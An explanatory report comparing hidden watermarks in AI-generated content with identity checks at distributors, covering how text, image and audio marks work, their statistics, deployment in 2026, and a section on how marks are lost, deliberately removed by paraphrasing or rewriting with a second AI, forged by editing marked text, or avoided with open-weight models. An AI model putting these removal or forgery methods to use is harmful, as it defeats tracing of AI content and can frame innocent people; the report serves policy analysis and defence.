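# Tracing AI content: watermarks in the model compared with identity checks at distributors

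## What are the two ways of making AI content answerable to someone?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video from a user's instructions, and people often cannot tell the results from human work. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, calls this material "synthetic content" and also applies the term to anything that an algorithm has significantly altered. Much of this content is harmless, but when a piece of it deceives or injures someone, the victim, the platform and the police all want to know where it came from and who can be held accountable.

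One way is to watermark the content. The company running an AI system can put a hidden mark into everything the system produces, and anyone with the right detector can check for it later. The other way is to require the businesses that help content reach its audience, such as video sites, advertising networks, telephone companies, web hosts and payment processors, to find out who their customers are. A law or a contract can impose this requirement. An item can then be traced to a name, whatever tool produced it.

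Lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate AI content where it is made. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) sorted 43 bills and laws from 2022 to the start of 2025, all but one of them American. Twenty-six require people who use AI tools to disclose it, and fourteen put that duty on providers, the companies that offer the tools. Their other categories are a ban on removing disclosures and an instruction to agencies to write standards. No category covers distributors that fail to identify their customers. This is partly because the researchers searched for terms such as "watermarking" and "deepfakes", which missed telephone and banking rules that never mention AI. The EU also starts with the maker. Its AI Act has required providers to mark their output since August 2026, with a grace period for older systems that ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's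 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

### One recording, from the model to the listener

In an invented case, a fraudster takes a few minutes of an engineering company director's speech from a conference video and feeds it to a commercial AI voice tool. The tool produces a recording in which the director seems to announce compensation for shareholders who register by Friday. The fraudster posts the recording on a video site, over a still photograph, and buys an advertisement on a social network to send people there. Automated calls play the first twenty seconds to several thousand telephone numbers. The registration page has a web address that differs from the company's own by one letter, and visitors pay a small fee by card.

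Real cases follow a similar pattern but involve larger sums. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports US charges against three people over a scheme that used fake voice and video of executives and lawyers.

NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. Tracing needs a slightly finer division, because the company that trains a model may not be the one that sells access to it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) therefore separates developers from providers. OpenAI is both, while Microsoft sells products that run on models OpenAI developed.

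| Link | In the invented case | What can happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The voice model | The developer can build a hidden mark into generation |
| Provider | The company selling the voice tool | The provider can mark each output and keep records of it |
| User | The fraudster | The law can demand a label, which a fraudster will leave off |
| Intermediaries | Video site, social network, telephone companies, domain registrar, web host, card processor | Each business can check who its customer is; some can also look for marks |
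| Audience | The shareholders | Listeners can read a label or try a detector |

Watermarking acts on the first two links and depends on someone further down the chain to look for the mark, while identity checks act on the fourth. NIST notes that most of the measures in its guide address creation and consumption, so few cover publication, where the intermediaries operate.

A watermark is part of the recording, so if it survives, the same mark could be found on the video site, in the advertisement and on the receiving end of a phone call. Identity records stay with the companies that made them. The video site has a record of the uploader, the social network has one of the advertiser, the telephone company has one of the caller, and the registrar has one of the web address's holder. These records may be under four different names. But the web address and the advertising account may be the best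 leads in the case, and they contain no AI output for a provider to mark.

Some AI content is made without a provider. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where the developer cannot see or control what it produces. A fraudster who does this still needs a video site and a phone line to reach people.

### Three questions that people run together

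Public argument tends to treat three questions as one: whether AI made a piece of content, which system made it, and who is responsible for publishing it. Much of the disappointment with watermarks comes from expecting them to identify who is responsible, when they were built to show whether AI made the content.

The first question is whether AI made the director's recording. Suppose the voice tool's provider runs its detector and finds a pattern in the sound that would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance. That is good evidence that the tool produced at least part of the recording. We learn much less if the detector finds nothing. Srinivasan explains that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so the recording might have come from another company's tool. The watermark might also have worn off, or the fraudster might have hired an impressionist. Results in between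 are easy to misread. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who learns that an essay is 68% likely to contain synthetic text and concludes, with too much confidence, that the student cheated. They would rather use watermarks to estimate how much of a platform's content is synthetic, much as epidemiologists test wastewater, than to judge single items.

Correctly detecting that AI was used can still mislead people about an image. Meta changed its labelling policy after users complained that real photographs they had only retouched with AI tools were getting the same label as wholly invented ones.

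Knowing that an AI system made the recording is not enough to identify which one. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on the watermark it puts in all its AI-generated images, notes that software that guesses from telltale flaws whether a picture is synthetic does not establish its origin. A watermark can show both that an image is synthetic and where it came from, because the key belongs to a particular provider. Finding Google's mark is good reason to think that Google's system made the image, unless someone has forged the mark.

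A plain watermark can't show which customer made a recording, because every customer of the voice tool gets the same one. If the engineering company used the tool, with the director's consent, to narrate a safety course in six languages, a detector would give the same result for the course as for the fraud. To distinguish between customers, a provider can hide an account number in the watermark. Susser and colleagues describe such personalised watermarks and think they are realistic for video but much less so for text, which has little room for hidden information.

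An account number would still identify whoever generated the recording, who may not be the person who published it. Susser and colleagues' own list of forensic questions ends with who is responsible for the content's *creation*. If an employee had made the clip as a joke for the director's leaving party, and the fraudster had copied it from a group chat, the account number would lead to the employee, while the video site's record of the uploader would lead to the fraudster, or at least to whatever identity the fraudster gave.

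That file has the opposite limitation. It holds a name, an address and perhaps a bank card, but nothing about how the recording was made. It would look the same if the fraudster had hired the impressionist. The file is therefore useless for measuring how much AI content is on the site. It is probably still the more valuable of the two records for the shareholders who lost money, since their complaint is about the fraud and would stand even if no computer had been involved.

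Harm and AI origin are separate properties. NIST notes that much synthetic content is not inherently harmful, and that authentic content can still harm or mislead. For example, a real recording of the director from 2019, cut so that an old warning sounds like this week's news, could sink the share price. Srinivasan reports that some scholars argue distribution may be more of a bottleneck than generation for spam and disinformation, since people could fake pictures in Photoshop long before generative AI. He replies that generative AI makes large volumes of fakes much cheaper. Both can be true, because if fakes cost almost nothing to make, the harder part is getting them in front of people.

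### The marks and the records

Fábrega and colleagues found five bills that use the word "watermark" without defining it, and a Pennsylvania bill that seems to mean a visible stamp covering 30% of the picture. In this report, a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the AI system puts into content while generating it, and that a detector with the key can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual forms: slight biases in word choice for text, faint patterns across the pixels for images and video, and faint patterns in the sound waves for audio. The director's recording would carry an inaudible watermark of the audio kind.

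Signed metadata is a record of origin that software attaches to a file and signs cryptographically, so that any tampering with the record shows. The best-known version, Content Credentials, follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. The voice tool might attach a record with its own name and the date. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), forging such a record is computationally infeasible, but a simple screen capture separates it from the content. Susser and colleagues contrast a digital signature, which ought to break when someone alters the document, with an AI watermark, which ought to survive alteration.

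A provider can also keep records without altering the content. A fingerprint is a condensed description of an item, which the provider stores for later matching. If police send in a compressed copy of the director's recording from the video site, its fingerprint may still match one on file even though the copy has changed. A generation log records each request, such as a certain account asking for forty seconds of speech on 3 March, along with the script it supplied. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) suggested logs for text and fingerprints for pictures in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's early version of its rules for providers. The final text makes both optional, according to *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) in the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor. In 2024 NIST observed that researchers had not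 yet studied the checking of content against stored output in any depth.

The basic tool on the distribution side is the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a business to establish and record who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks, for example, ask for a passport before they open an account. Under a KYC rule for advertising, the social network would have to record who was paying before it ran the fraudster's advertisement.

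A registrant code links each item to the publisher or rights owner who released it. An issuing body assigns them the code, and they include it in the identifier of everything they release. Recorded music uses the International Standard Recording Code, a twelve-character identifier that starts with a code for whoever registered the recording. A similar scheme for online video would put the uploader's code in the identifier of every clip.

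Attribution means linking a piece of content to the person or organisation responsible for it. For the recording, this could mean showing that the uploader, the advertiser and the holder of the web address are the same person, and identifying that person by a name that a court can use. Finding the voice tool's watermark in the recording is not enough to establish who is responsible.

### Who is trying to avoid being found

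NIST lists the sophistication of the people who make and spread content among the factors that determine how much harm the content does. Sophistication also matters for tracing, because a check that catches one kind of person may not catch another. Most of these people fall into four groups.

Careless users, such as the employee with the leaving-party joke, have nothing to hide. They post under their own names and give no thought to labels, but they can still destroy a mark by accident. Fábrega and colleagues warn that everyday steps such as image compression often remove marks, so they worry about bills that would criminalise removal.

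Commercial spammers and fraudsters work for money, usually at volume. The director's recording is the kind of thing they produce. It earns nothing without an audience and a way to collect payment, so a fraudster has to become a customer of several services, and will drop any channel that costs more than it brings in.

An individual harasser has one target, often someone they know. Typically, they make a fake nude picture of a former partner and send it to her colleagues. NIST treats such intimate imagery as a harm concentrated on particular people, unlike disinformation, whose harm is spread thinly across everyone who sees it. A free tool and a messaging group are enough, so the harasser may never deal with a business that checks identities. However, they also may not know or care that the picture carries a watermark.

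An organised or state-backed operation has staff, money and patience. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider adds anything to the output, and it can set up companies or pay strangers to pass identity checks on its behalf. Srinivasan expected watermarking to be of limited use in high-stakes settings, and that seems most clearly right for this kind of opponent. Such an operation also has the strongest motive to forge a watermark. If it can add an AI company's watermark to a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe, the minister can call the recording a fake and cite the detector's result as evidence.

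## How does a watermark in the model work, and can it name a person?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the fraudster in the invented case has a chatbot write the registration page. After "The board is", the model might give "pleased" 40%, "delighted" 30%, "proud" 20% and all other tokens 10% combined. Readers will not care which one is picked. A text watermark ties hundreds of such choices to a secret key, so anyone with the key can later check whether the choices follow it.

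### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known scheme. Before each token, the software feeds the key and the previous token into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the probabilities of the green tokens somewhat and makes its random pick as usual. If "delighted" is green while "pleased" and "proud" are red, "delighted" might rise from 30% to about 50%. The lists change with each token, so no word is green throughout the page. When the model is almost certain to pick a red token, the increase is too small to prevent it.

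The detector needs the key but not the model. It goes through the page, rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green tokens. A person writing without the key would land on green only as often as chance allows, so the test resembles checking whether a coin is fair. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score is

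z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator of z is the number of green tokens above what chance predicts, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a page has 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, and half the vocabulary is green. Chance predicts 100 green tokens, give or take about 7. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries. That estimate uses a bell curve, which slightly understates the false-alarm rate. Counting the coin-toss outcomes exactly gives about one in 75,000.

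This number is the probability that a human-written page would score so high, which is easily mistaken for the probability that a human wrote the page. A detector that tests nine million human-written pages at this threshold will flag about a hundred of them. How seriously to take any one flag depends on how many watermarked pages were also tested.

### Keeping the model's own probabilities

A green list changes the odds of the model choosing each word, and a provider may not want to alter a product that millions of people use. Other schemes leave the odds unchanged and replace only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves are just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the digits in a record of the game.

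Anthropic traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, now usually called Gumbel-max sampling. The software uses the key and the preceding text to assign each candidate token a number u between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. If the only candidates are "pleased" at 60% with u = 0.5 and "delighted" at 40% with u = 0.7, the results are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the software picks "delighted". Over many keys, it would pick "delighted" 40% of the time, matching the model's probability. Chosen tokens tend to have a u close to 1, so the detector adds up −log(1−u) over the whole text. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

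Once the key and the context are fixed, though, this method involves no randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, mention that it tends to give identical answers to identical prompts, which chatbot users would soon notice.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, runs a knockout tournament to choose each token. It first draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, sometimes with repeats, such as "pleased", "delighted", "pleased" and "proud". In the first round, the key gives each word a 0 or a 1, and the word with the higher value in each pair advances. If "pleased" has 0 and the other two have 1, "delighted" meets "proud" in the final. The final uses fresh values, and if only "proud" has a 1, the model writes "proud". A random draw settles ties, and real versions run many more rounds. Without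 knowledge of the key, every candidate has the same chance of winning, so the winner is distributed like a single ordinary draw from the model. The detector recomputes the values of the words in a text, which average about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

OpenAI built its own method, textGrain, for more control over the trade-off between detectability and variety in the answers to a single prompt. According to OpenAI's help pages, the system makes several adjusted sets of word probabilities at each step. Each set favours different words, but together they average out to the model's original probabilities. The key determines which set is used, and the model then makes a fresh random choice of word using those probabilities.

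The companies' tests suggest that readers don't notice these marks. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found that turning the watermark on changed its benchmark scores no more than they normally vary between runs.

### Text with little room for choice

All of these schemes need steps where several tokens would fit. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. Susser and colleagues note that computer code usually has less entropy than stories do, so the same system leaves a weaker mark on code. Swapping in a synonym can stop a program from running, but the comments in code can still carry some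 of the mark.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those of 400 tokens, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection in mathematics was "substantially lower". Detection also varied by language. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages and detected the mark in 69.0% of the Spanish answers but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones, before it strengthened the mark for languages with lower detection rates.

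Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max when the text is very predictable. An unedited Gumbel-max text of n tokens stays detectable until the probability left for alternatives to the model's favourite token falls to around 1/n, below which no detector can work. For the basic form of textGrain, the limit is around 1/√n. In a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, the limits are 0.01% for Gumbel-max and 1% for textGrain. The gap comes from textGrain's fixed number of adjusted sets. The variety textGrain preserves isn't the cause, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy scheme that preserves just as much and stays detectable where textGrain does not. The theorem matters for long stretches of predictable text. Ordinary prose is far above both limits, so the theorem does not conflict with OpenAI's finding that textGrain detects at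 least about as much marked text as SynthID-Text does.

Susser and colleagues count images, audio and video as relatively easy to mark, because they leave much more room than text for changes that people won't notice. In a picture of a million pixels, for example, almost any pixel can shift very slightly without anyone seeing it. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods for images. Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the random noise from which an image generator starts, and the detector runs the generation backwards to recover it. Stable Signature retrains the part of the generator that produces the final pixels, so that every picture contains a fixed string of bits. VideoSeal uses one trained network to write a string of bits into finished content and another to read it back. For Stable Signature and VideoSeal, the detector counts matching bits, much as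 the text detector counts green tokens. Audio marks need clips of some length, and OpenAI recommends 10 to 60 seconds.

### When a key is unlucky

The one-in-90,000 figure is an average over all the keys a provider might have picked, but in practice the provider picks one and uses it for everything. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys for each of several schemes on thousands of unmarked texts, with every detector set to a false-positive rate of 1%. Around one green-list key in ten flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text. The green lists for such a key happen to include common word pairs, such as "the" and the words that often follow it, so the detector counts too many green words in almost everything people write. The average over all keys stayed below 1%, so a provider that checked only the average would miss the problem.

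SynthID-Text had a different problem. Its main published detector uses a score with no known formula for unmarked text, so someone has to set the threshold by testing it on a sample of human writing. Dao and colleagues set it on web pages, and the threshold worked well on other web pages. On Python code, all 1,000 keys failed, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked code. Google has not published the exact detector it runs, so its real error rate may be lower. But code is not an unusual thing to give a detector, and the result is a good reason to ask, before accusing anyone, what kind of text the detector was calibrated on.

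For schemes with a known formula, the provider can reduce this risk by requiring more evidence. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, then no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average over the limit. The risk of drawing one of those keys and the risk of a false positive with any other key then add up to at most 1%. On the 200-token page, the provider would have to require 129 green tokens instead of the 117 needed for a plain 1% threshold. On texts of 1,000 tokens, the stricter threshold lowered detection of the green-list mark only from 99.8% to 99.3%, but the drop is larger on short texts.

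### From a system to a customer

The whole service has so far used one key, so a match points only to the service. To make a match point to an account, a provider can hide an account number in the text as a payload or give each customer a separate key.

A payload of n bits can distinguish 2^n accounts, so a billion accounts need 30 bits. *SAEMark* (2025) summarises a 2024 scheme by Qu and colleagues that splits the account number into short segments. The key assigns each token to one segment, and that segment's value helps determine the green list for the token. A detector can recover the number by trying every possible value of each segment and keeping the one that makes the most tokens green.

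The segments have to divide the evidence among them. Suppose 200 tokens carry 30 bits in ten segments of three bits. Each segment gets 20 tokens and has eight possible values. If marked text is 65% green, as in the earlier example, about 13 of the 20 tokens will be green under the true value. Each of the seven wrong values will average 10, but the highest of the seven will typically also reach about 13. The detector therefore has roughly an even chance of getting each segment right and almost no chance of getting all ten, even though the same 200 tokens were ample for showing that the system wrote the page. *HiMark* (2026), which proposes a layered version of the SynthID tournament for payloads, identifies this sparse evidence per bit as a main obstacle.

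Better designs have made a large difference. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets each token carry evidence about several bits at once and adds an error-correcting code, which is redundancy that allows some wrong bits to be repaired. It also reserves separate layers of the mark for detecting whether a text is marked at all. From texts of 200 tokens, it recovered 89.8% of 32-bit messages in full, compared with 20.8% for an earlier scheme, BiMark. With 10% of the tokens replaced and 16-bit messages, enough for 65,536 accounts, the figures were 86.0% and 30.7%. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has room for a user number, a time and a model number, and leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged.

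So Susser and colleagues' doubt about personalised marks for text now seems less justified, at least for a few paragraphs that nobody has rewritten. But a one-in-ten failure rate is serious when the output is a name. If a billion accounts each have a 30-bit number, about 93% of the possible numbers are assigned, so a single wrong bit will usually name an innocent customer. The provider can prevent most of these misidentifications by using longer numbers and leaving the great majority unassigned. With ten extra check bits, only about one random misreading in a thousand would pass the check, but the text would have to carry 40 bits.

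Giving each customer a separate key avoids the problem of reading bits. The detector runs the ordinary test once per customer, using all 200 tokens each time, and looks for a match. But at the threshold of 130 green tokens, testing one text against a million customers' keys will produce about 11 false matches (a million divided by 90,000). An investigator would get about a dozen names, probably including the right one. To reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.01, each test must have a false-positive chance of one in 100 million, which requires a z of about 5.6, or 140 green tokens out of 200.

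A provider can't raise the share of green tokens in a given text, but a longer text gives stronger evidence. If 65% of tokens are green, reaching a z of 4.2 takes 200 tokens and reaching 5.6 takes about 350. Even with a billion keys, 500 tokens would be enough. Several short posts from one social media profile could also add up to enough tokens, provided that the same customer generated them all. An investigator who already suspects a particular person needs to test only that person's key, and the original 130 tokens are enough for that.

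These calculations assume that no key is unusually prone to false matches, and the finding by Dao and colleagues is more troubling when every customer has a key. A customer with an unlucky key would be falsely matched again and again, and each new match would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) presents another payload design and advises encrypting or anonymising any number embedded in the text, and never treating the watermark as the only evidence in a high-stakes case. A random number that only the provider can match to an account would follow that advice. The number identifies a person only if the provider knows who holds the account, and the provider may have only an email address.

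### Searching the provider's records

A provider that keeps its output can search its generation logs for the suspect text and find the customer's account and the time, without needing a watermark payload. Puccetti's study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), treats logging as one of five ways to make AI text detectable. He suggests it could complement watermarks and metadata for general-purpose chatbots. He also expects schools to use self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read.

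The police would send the text of the fraudster's registration page to the chatbot company, which would search its logged answers. A search for the complete page would fail if the fraudster had changed one word, so a practical system would index short overlapping runs of words, or a numerical summary of the meaning, and look for the closest entries. This works even for code and other text too predictable to carry much of a watermark. Chance matches are rare when a long run of the text survives unchanged. If each token carries one bit of uncertainty, a run of 50 tokens has about 10^15 possible versions, far more than a billion logged answers could cover. Short stock answers are harder to trace, because thousands of customers may have received the same one.

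Log matching has practical drawbacks. It works only while the provider keeps the record, and only the provider can search. The provider has to store what its customers generate, which intrudes on their privacy much more than a mark that contains no name. The police also have to guess which company to ask, or ask them all. A plain watermark would help them identify whose logs to search.

### What the companies run in late 2026

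In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed OpenAI's text watermark as unreleased research. The EU's marking rule has since changed that. Puccetti points out that the rule does not cover marks that hold longer messages. No text watermark now in use is known to carry a customer's identity.

| Content | Mark | Who may run the detector | Customer identity in the mark |
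|---|---|---|---|
| Claude text | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Approved organisations | None, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI images and audio | SynthID | Anyone | None, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI text | textGrain, by default only in the EU | Approved research institutions | None, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini text | SynthID-Text | Google, which holds the key | No place for it in the published method |

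Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026 and has since added it to many older models. It applies the mark everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The company states that nothing in the mark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. The detector can only estimate the likelihood that Claude had a part in the text, and it cannot tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. A light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings for choosing tokens. The detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement,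 media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as some businesses that must check their own output.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) dates SynthID for images to May and for audio to 31 July, and the company announced the extension to text in the EU on 5 October. Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface can turn on the text watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A fraudster in Chicago who used ChatGPT to write a registration page would therefore get no watermark in the text, but a recording made with OpenAI's audio tools would have one. Anyone can upload an image, a sound file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checker. Text is not included because, Rijo reports, OpenAI was worried about missed watermarks and false positives.

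According to Dao and colleagues, Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and puts an image watermark in all its AI-generated pictures. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* reports that Google has also released the text method as open-source software. Anyone can use the software to mark and detect text with their own key, but it can't detect Google's mark without Google's key.

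Under these access rules, police who had only the text of the registration page could apply to Anthropic for its detector. OpenAI's programme for text is open to research, academic and similar institutions, which excludes a fraud investigation. A positive result from either company would identify the chatbot. To identify the user, police would still have to ask the company for whatever account records it had kept.

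## How easily is a watermark lost, removed, forged or avoided?

A provider can watermark everything its system produces and still find no watermark in a copy the police send in. The watermark may have been lost in ordinary handling, or someone may have removed it. People can also put a watermark on content the provider never made, or use a model that doesn't add one.

### Lost in ordinary handling

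Short passages hold too little evidence. The EU's code of practice exempts very short text, defined as under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University. At about 150 words, the fraudster's registration page is right at that limit, and most social media posts fall below it. Puccetti is more optimistic and sees only limited problems in texts longer than 30 to 50 words. He points out that anything shorter has usually appeared in many places already, so it's hard to call it human or AI.

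Editing removes a larger share of the watermark's evidence than of the words. The 200-token page in the earlier example has 130 green tokens, and the detector needs 117 for a 1% false-positive rate. If an editor replaces a quarter of the words, chosen at random, a token still counts as evidence only if both it and the token before it survive, because the previous token determines the green list. That happens with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The surplus of 30 green tokens therefore shrinks to about 17, which leaves the page right at the threshold. SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens, as Dao and colleagues note, so five tokens in a row have to survive, and the probability drops to 24%. A mark of the same strength would then have a surplus of only about seven. OpenAI's own figures, which Rijo reported, are consistent with this, as detection fell to 17% after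 25% of the words had changed.

A provider can make the watermark less fragile by using a shorter context, but this raises the risk of false accusations. Dao and colleagues found that a longer context greatly reduces the number of unlucky keys, which flag too much human writing.

Translation removes the watermark because it replaces every word. If another company's chatbot does the translation, the new text may carry that company's watermark instead.

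Images and sound have more room for a mark, but they also go through more processing. OpenAI says compression, cropping, noise and format conversion can degrade its watermarks. A screenshot can preserve a watermark because it copies the pixels, but it doesn't copy the original file's signed metadata. In the invented case, the video site compresses the director's recording once, and the telephone network compresses the twenty-second extract again. A detector might well find the watermark in the video site's copy but miss it in the extract sent by telephone.

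### Deliberate removal

The best-known theoretical result on removal is a proof in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. A watermark is strong in this sense if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly damaging the content. A weak watermark only has to withstand certain kinds of change, such as a limited number of edits.

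One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the original prompt as well as the marked text did. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve the text's quality, and that enough of these changes will eventually turn it into any other good answer, leaving no trace of the original. Mathematicians call this mixing, as when shuffling a pack of cards erases its starting order. The resulting text no longer depends on the provider's key, so the detector will flag it no more often than it flags human writing. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

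The proof covers more than paraphrasing, because the new text can have a different meaning. A student hiding chatbot use, for example, needs only another essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three text schemes. For the green-list mark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to detect. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals only slightly.

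Zhang and colleagues relied on the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than producing it. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested that on 795 altered texts that people had compared with the originals. The best automatic judge scored about 77% on a standard measure of agreement with the human verdicts, and its mistakes would accumulate over hundreds of changes. The team also tested the mixing assumption by taking two answers to the same prompt, altering one of them up to a thousand times, and asking language models which of the two the altered text had come from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the texts were far from fully mixed.

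Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested seven ways of altering text against three watermarking schemes. On average, the alterations removed the watermark in 26% of attempts. Ten volunteers compared samples of the successful results with the originals and judged the quality to be intact in only about 40%, which lowers the rate of removal without loss of quality to about 10%.

But that average overstates how well watermarks survive, because it includes methods that rarely work, and a real attacker would pick a good one. The best method for each scheme succeeded 18%, 23% and 49% of the time after human review. A mark can also disappear long before a text is fully shuffled. In the tracing test, a quarter of the attacks removed the mark, though every text was still recognisable. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that better judges could make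 the attack viable, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted. Puccetti takes the episode as a reason to trust tests over theorems, which seems fair as long as people keep repeating the tests.

Computer code may be an exception. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the quality assumption fails for code because the attacker would have to check that an altered program still does exactly what the prompt asked, and no procedure can do that for all programs. But a student whose homework only has to pass the teacher's ten tests can check an altered program by running similar tests at home.

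For images, *CLUE-MARK* (2024) argues that no watermarking scheme can have all four of these properties: it detects its own marks, it rarely flags other images, nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, and the mark survives every change that preserves quality. If marked and unmarked images are equally good, replacing a marked image with an unmarked one preserves quality, so the detector would have to flag the unmarked image too. The argument doesn't rule out a mark that survives most such changes, which a provider could accept.

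*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) cites earlier studies in which researchers evaded image detectors with changes that people could not see, and a 2024 study that found audio watermarks very vulnerable. It is a position paper against watermarking AI output, so Kherraz chose studies that show its weaknesses.

Most people who want to remove a text watermark won't make random changes, since they can ask a second AI system to rewrite the text. Puccetti notes that this can erase the first provider's watermark. If the second system adds its own watermark, a detector can still show that AI was involved, but an investigator who follows that watermark will ask the wrong company for its records. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated.

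Weak marks still have uses, as Zhang and colleagues say. They can help developers keep AI text out of training data, and they make cheating less convenient. They will also catch careless users, who are probably the majority.

### Forged marks

Forging a watermark is worse than removing one when someone can lose a job or a court case over the result of a watermark check, because forging creates false evidence rather than destroying evidence.

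Susser and colleagues explain that most current schemes use the same key to write and find the mark, so anyone who has the complete detector can also mark new content. Providers can keep the key on their own servers and check items that outsiders submit. This prevents outsiders from copying the key directly, but enough queries to a closed detector may still reveal how to get around it. Researchers are working on marks that anyone can check but only the provider can write. However, Susser and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that these are unlikely to be very robust. A forger may also try to learn the pattern from many marked texts. Puccetti rates watermarks as partly learnable by people with considerable expertise.

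A forger can avoid all of this by starting from content that already has a genuine mark. Suppose the engineering company uses a chatbot to write a safety notice, and someone changes "must not" to "may" in one line. Nearly all the green words are still there, so the detector's result hardly changes, and the chatbot now appears to have given dangerous advice. Puccetti describes a general dilemma in which marks that survive editing are open to this kind of forgery, while marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Using both does not solve the problem, because the forger can strip the metadata and then edit the text.

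Forging a plain watermark harms the provider, or anyone whose genuine recording the forger marks as AI-made. Kherraz thinks that false marks on genuine recordings could destroy public trust in watermarks altogether, even if detectors made few mistakes of their own. A watermark that carries an account number would also put customers at risk. If the employee who made the leaving-party clip sent a marked email, the recipient could change one sentence into a threat, and the number would still lead to the employee. The error-correcting codes that keep such numbers readable after editing would help the forger. The provider's generation log might clear the employee by showing the email without the threat, but only if the provider had kept the log.

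Susser and colleagues point out that in court, lawyers can call experts to contest a watermark and a judge can weigh their testimony. Schools and video sites seldom have anything comparable.

### Models that add no mark

The attacks above assume that the attacker starts with marked content. Harel-Canada and colleagues observe that removal only matters when the attacker has no unmarked model of similar quality, because otherwise the attacker can generate a fresh answer. Puccetti reports that several open-weight models already perform comparably to closed ones, and a fraudster who runs one of them at home has no mark to remove.

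Puccetti's list of nine widely used chat services, last updated in October 2025, gives a rough idea of the gap. Six of the nine providers had released the weights of their models. The other three services were ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all now have text watermarks, though ChatGPT's is on by default only in the EU. The list counts Minerva, a university project in Rome, the same as ChatGPT, so the share of all AI text that carries a mark is probably much higher than three in nine. The count of six also leaves out Google, which releases the open-weight Gemma models alongside Gemini.

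Anthropic counts around 190 signatories to the EU's code, but signing is only a promise to mark content, and coverage is uneven even within one company. Anthropic's table lists 19 models with text watermarks, six of which may not mark text reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

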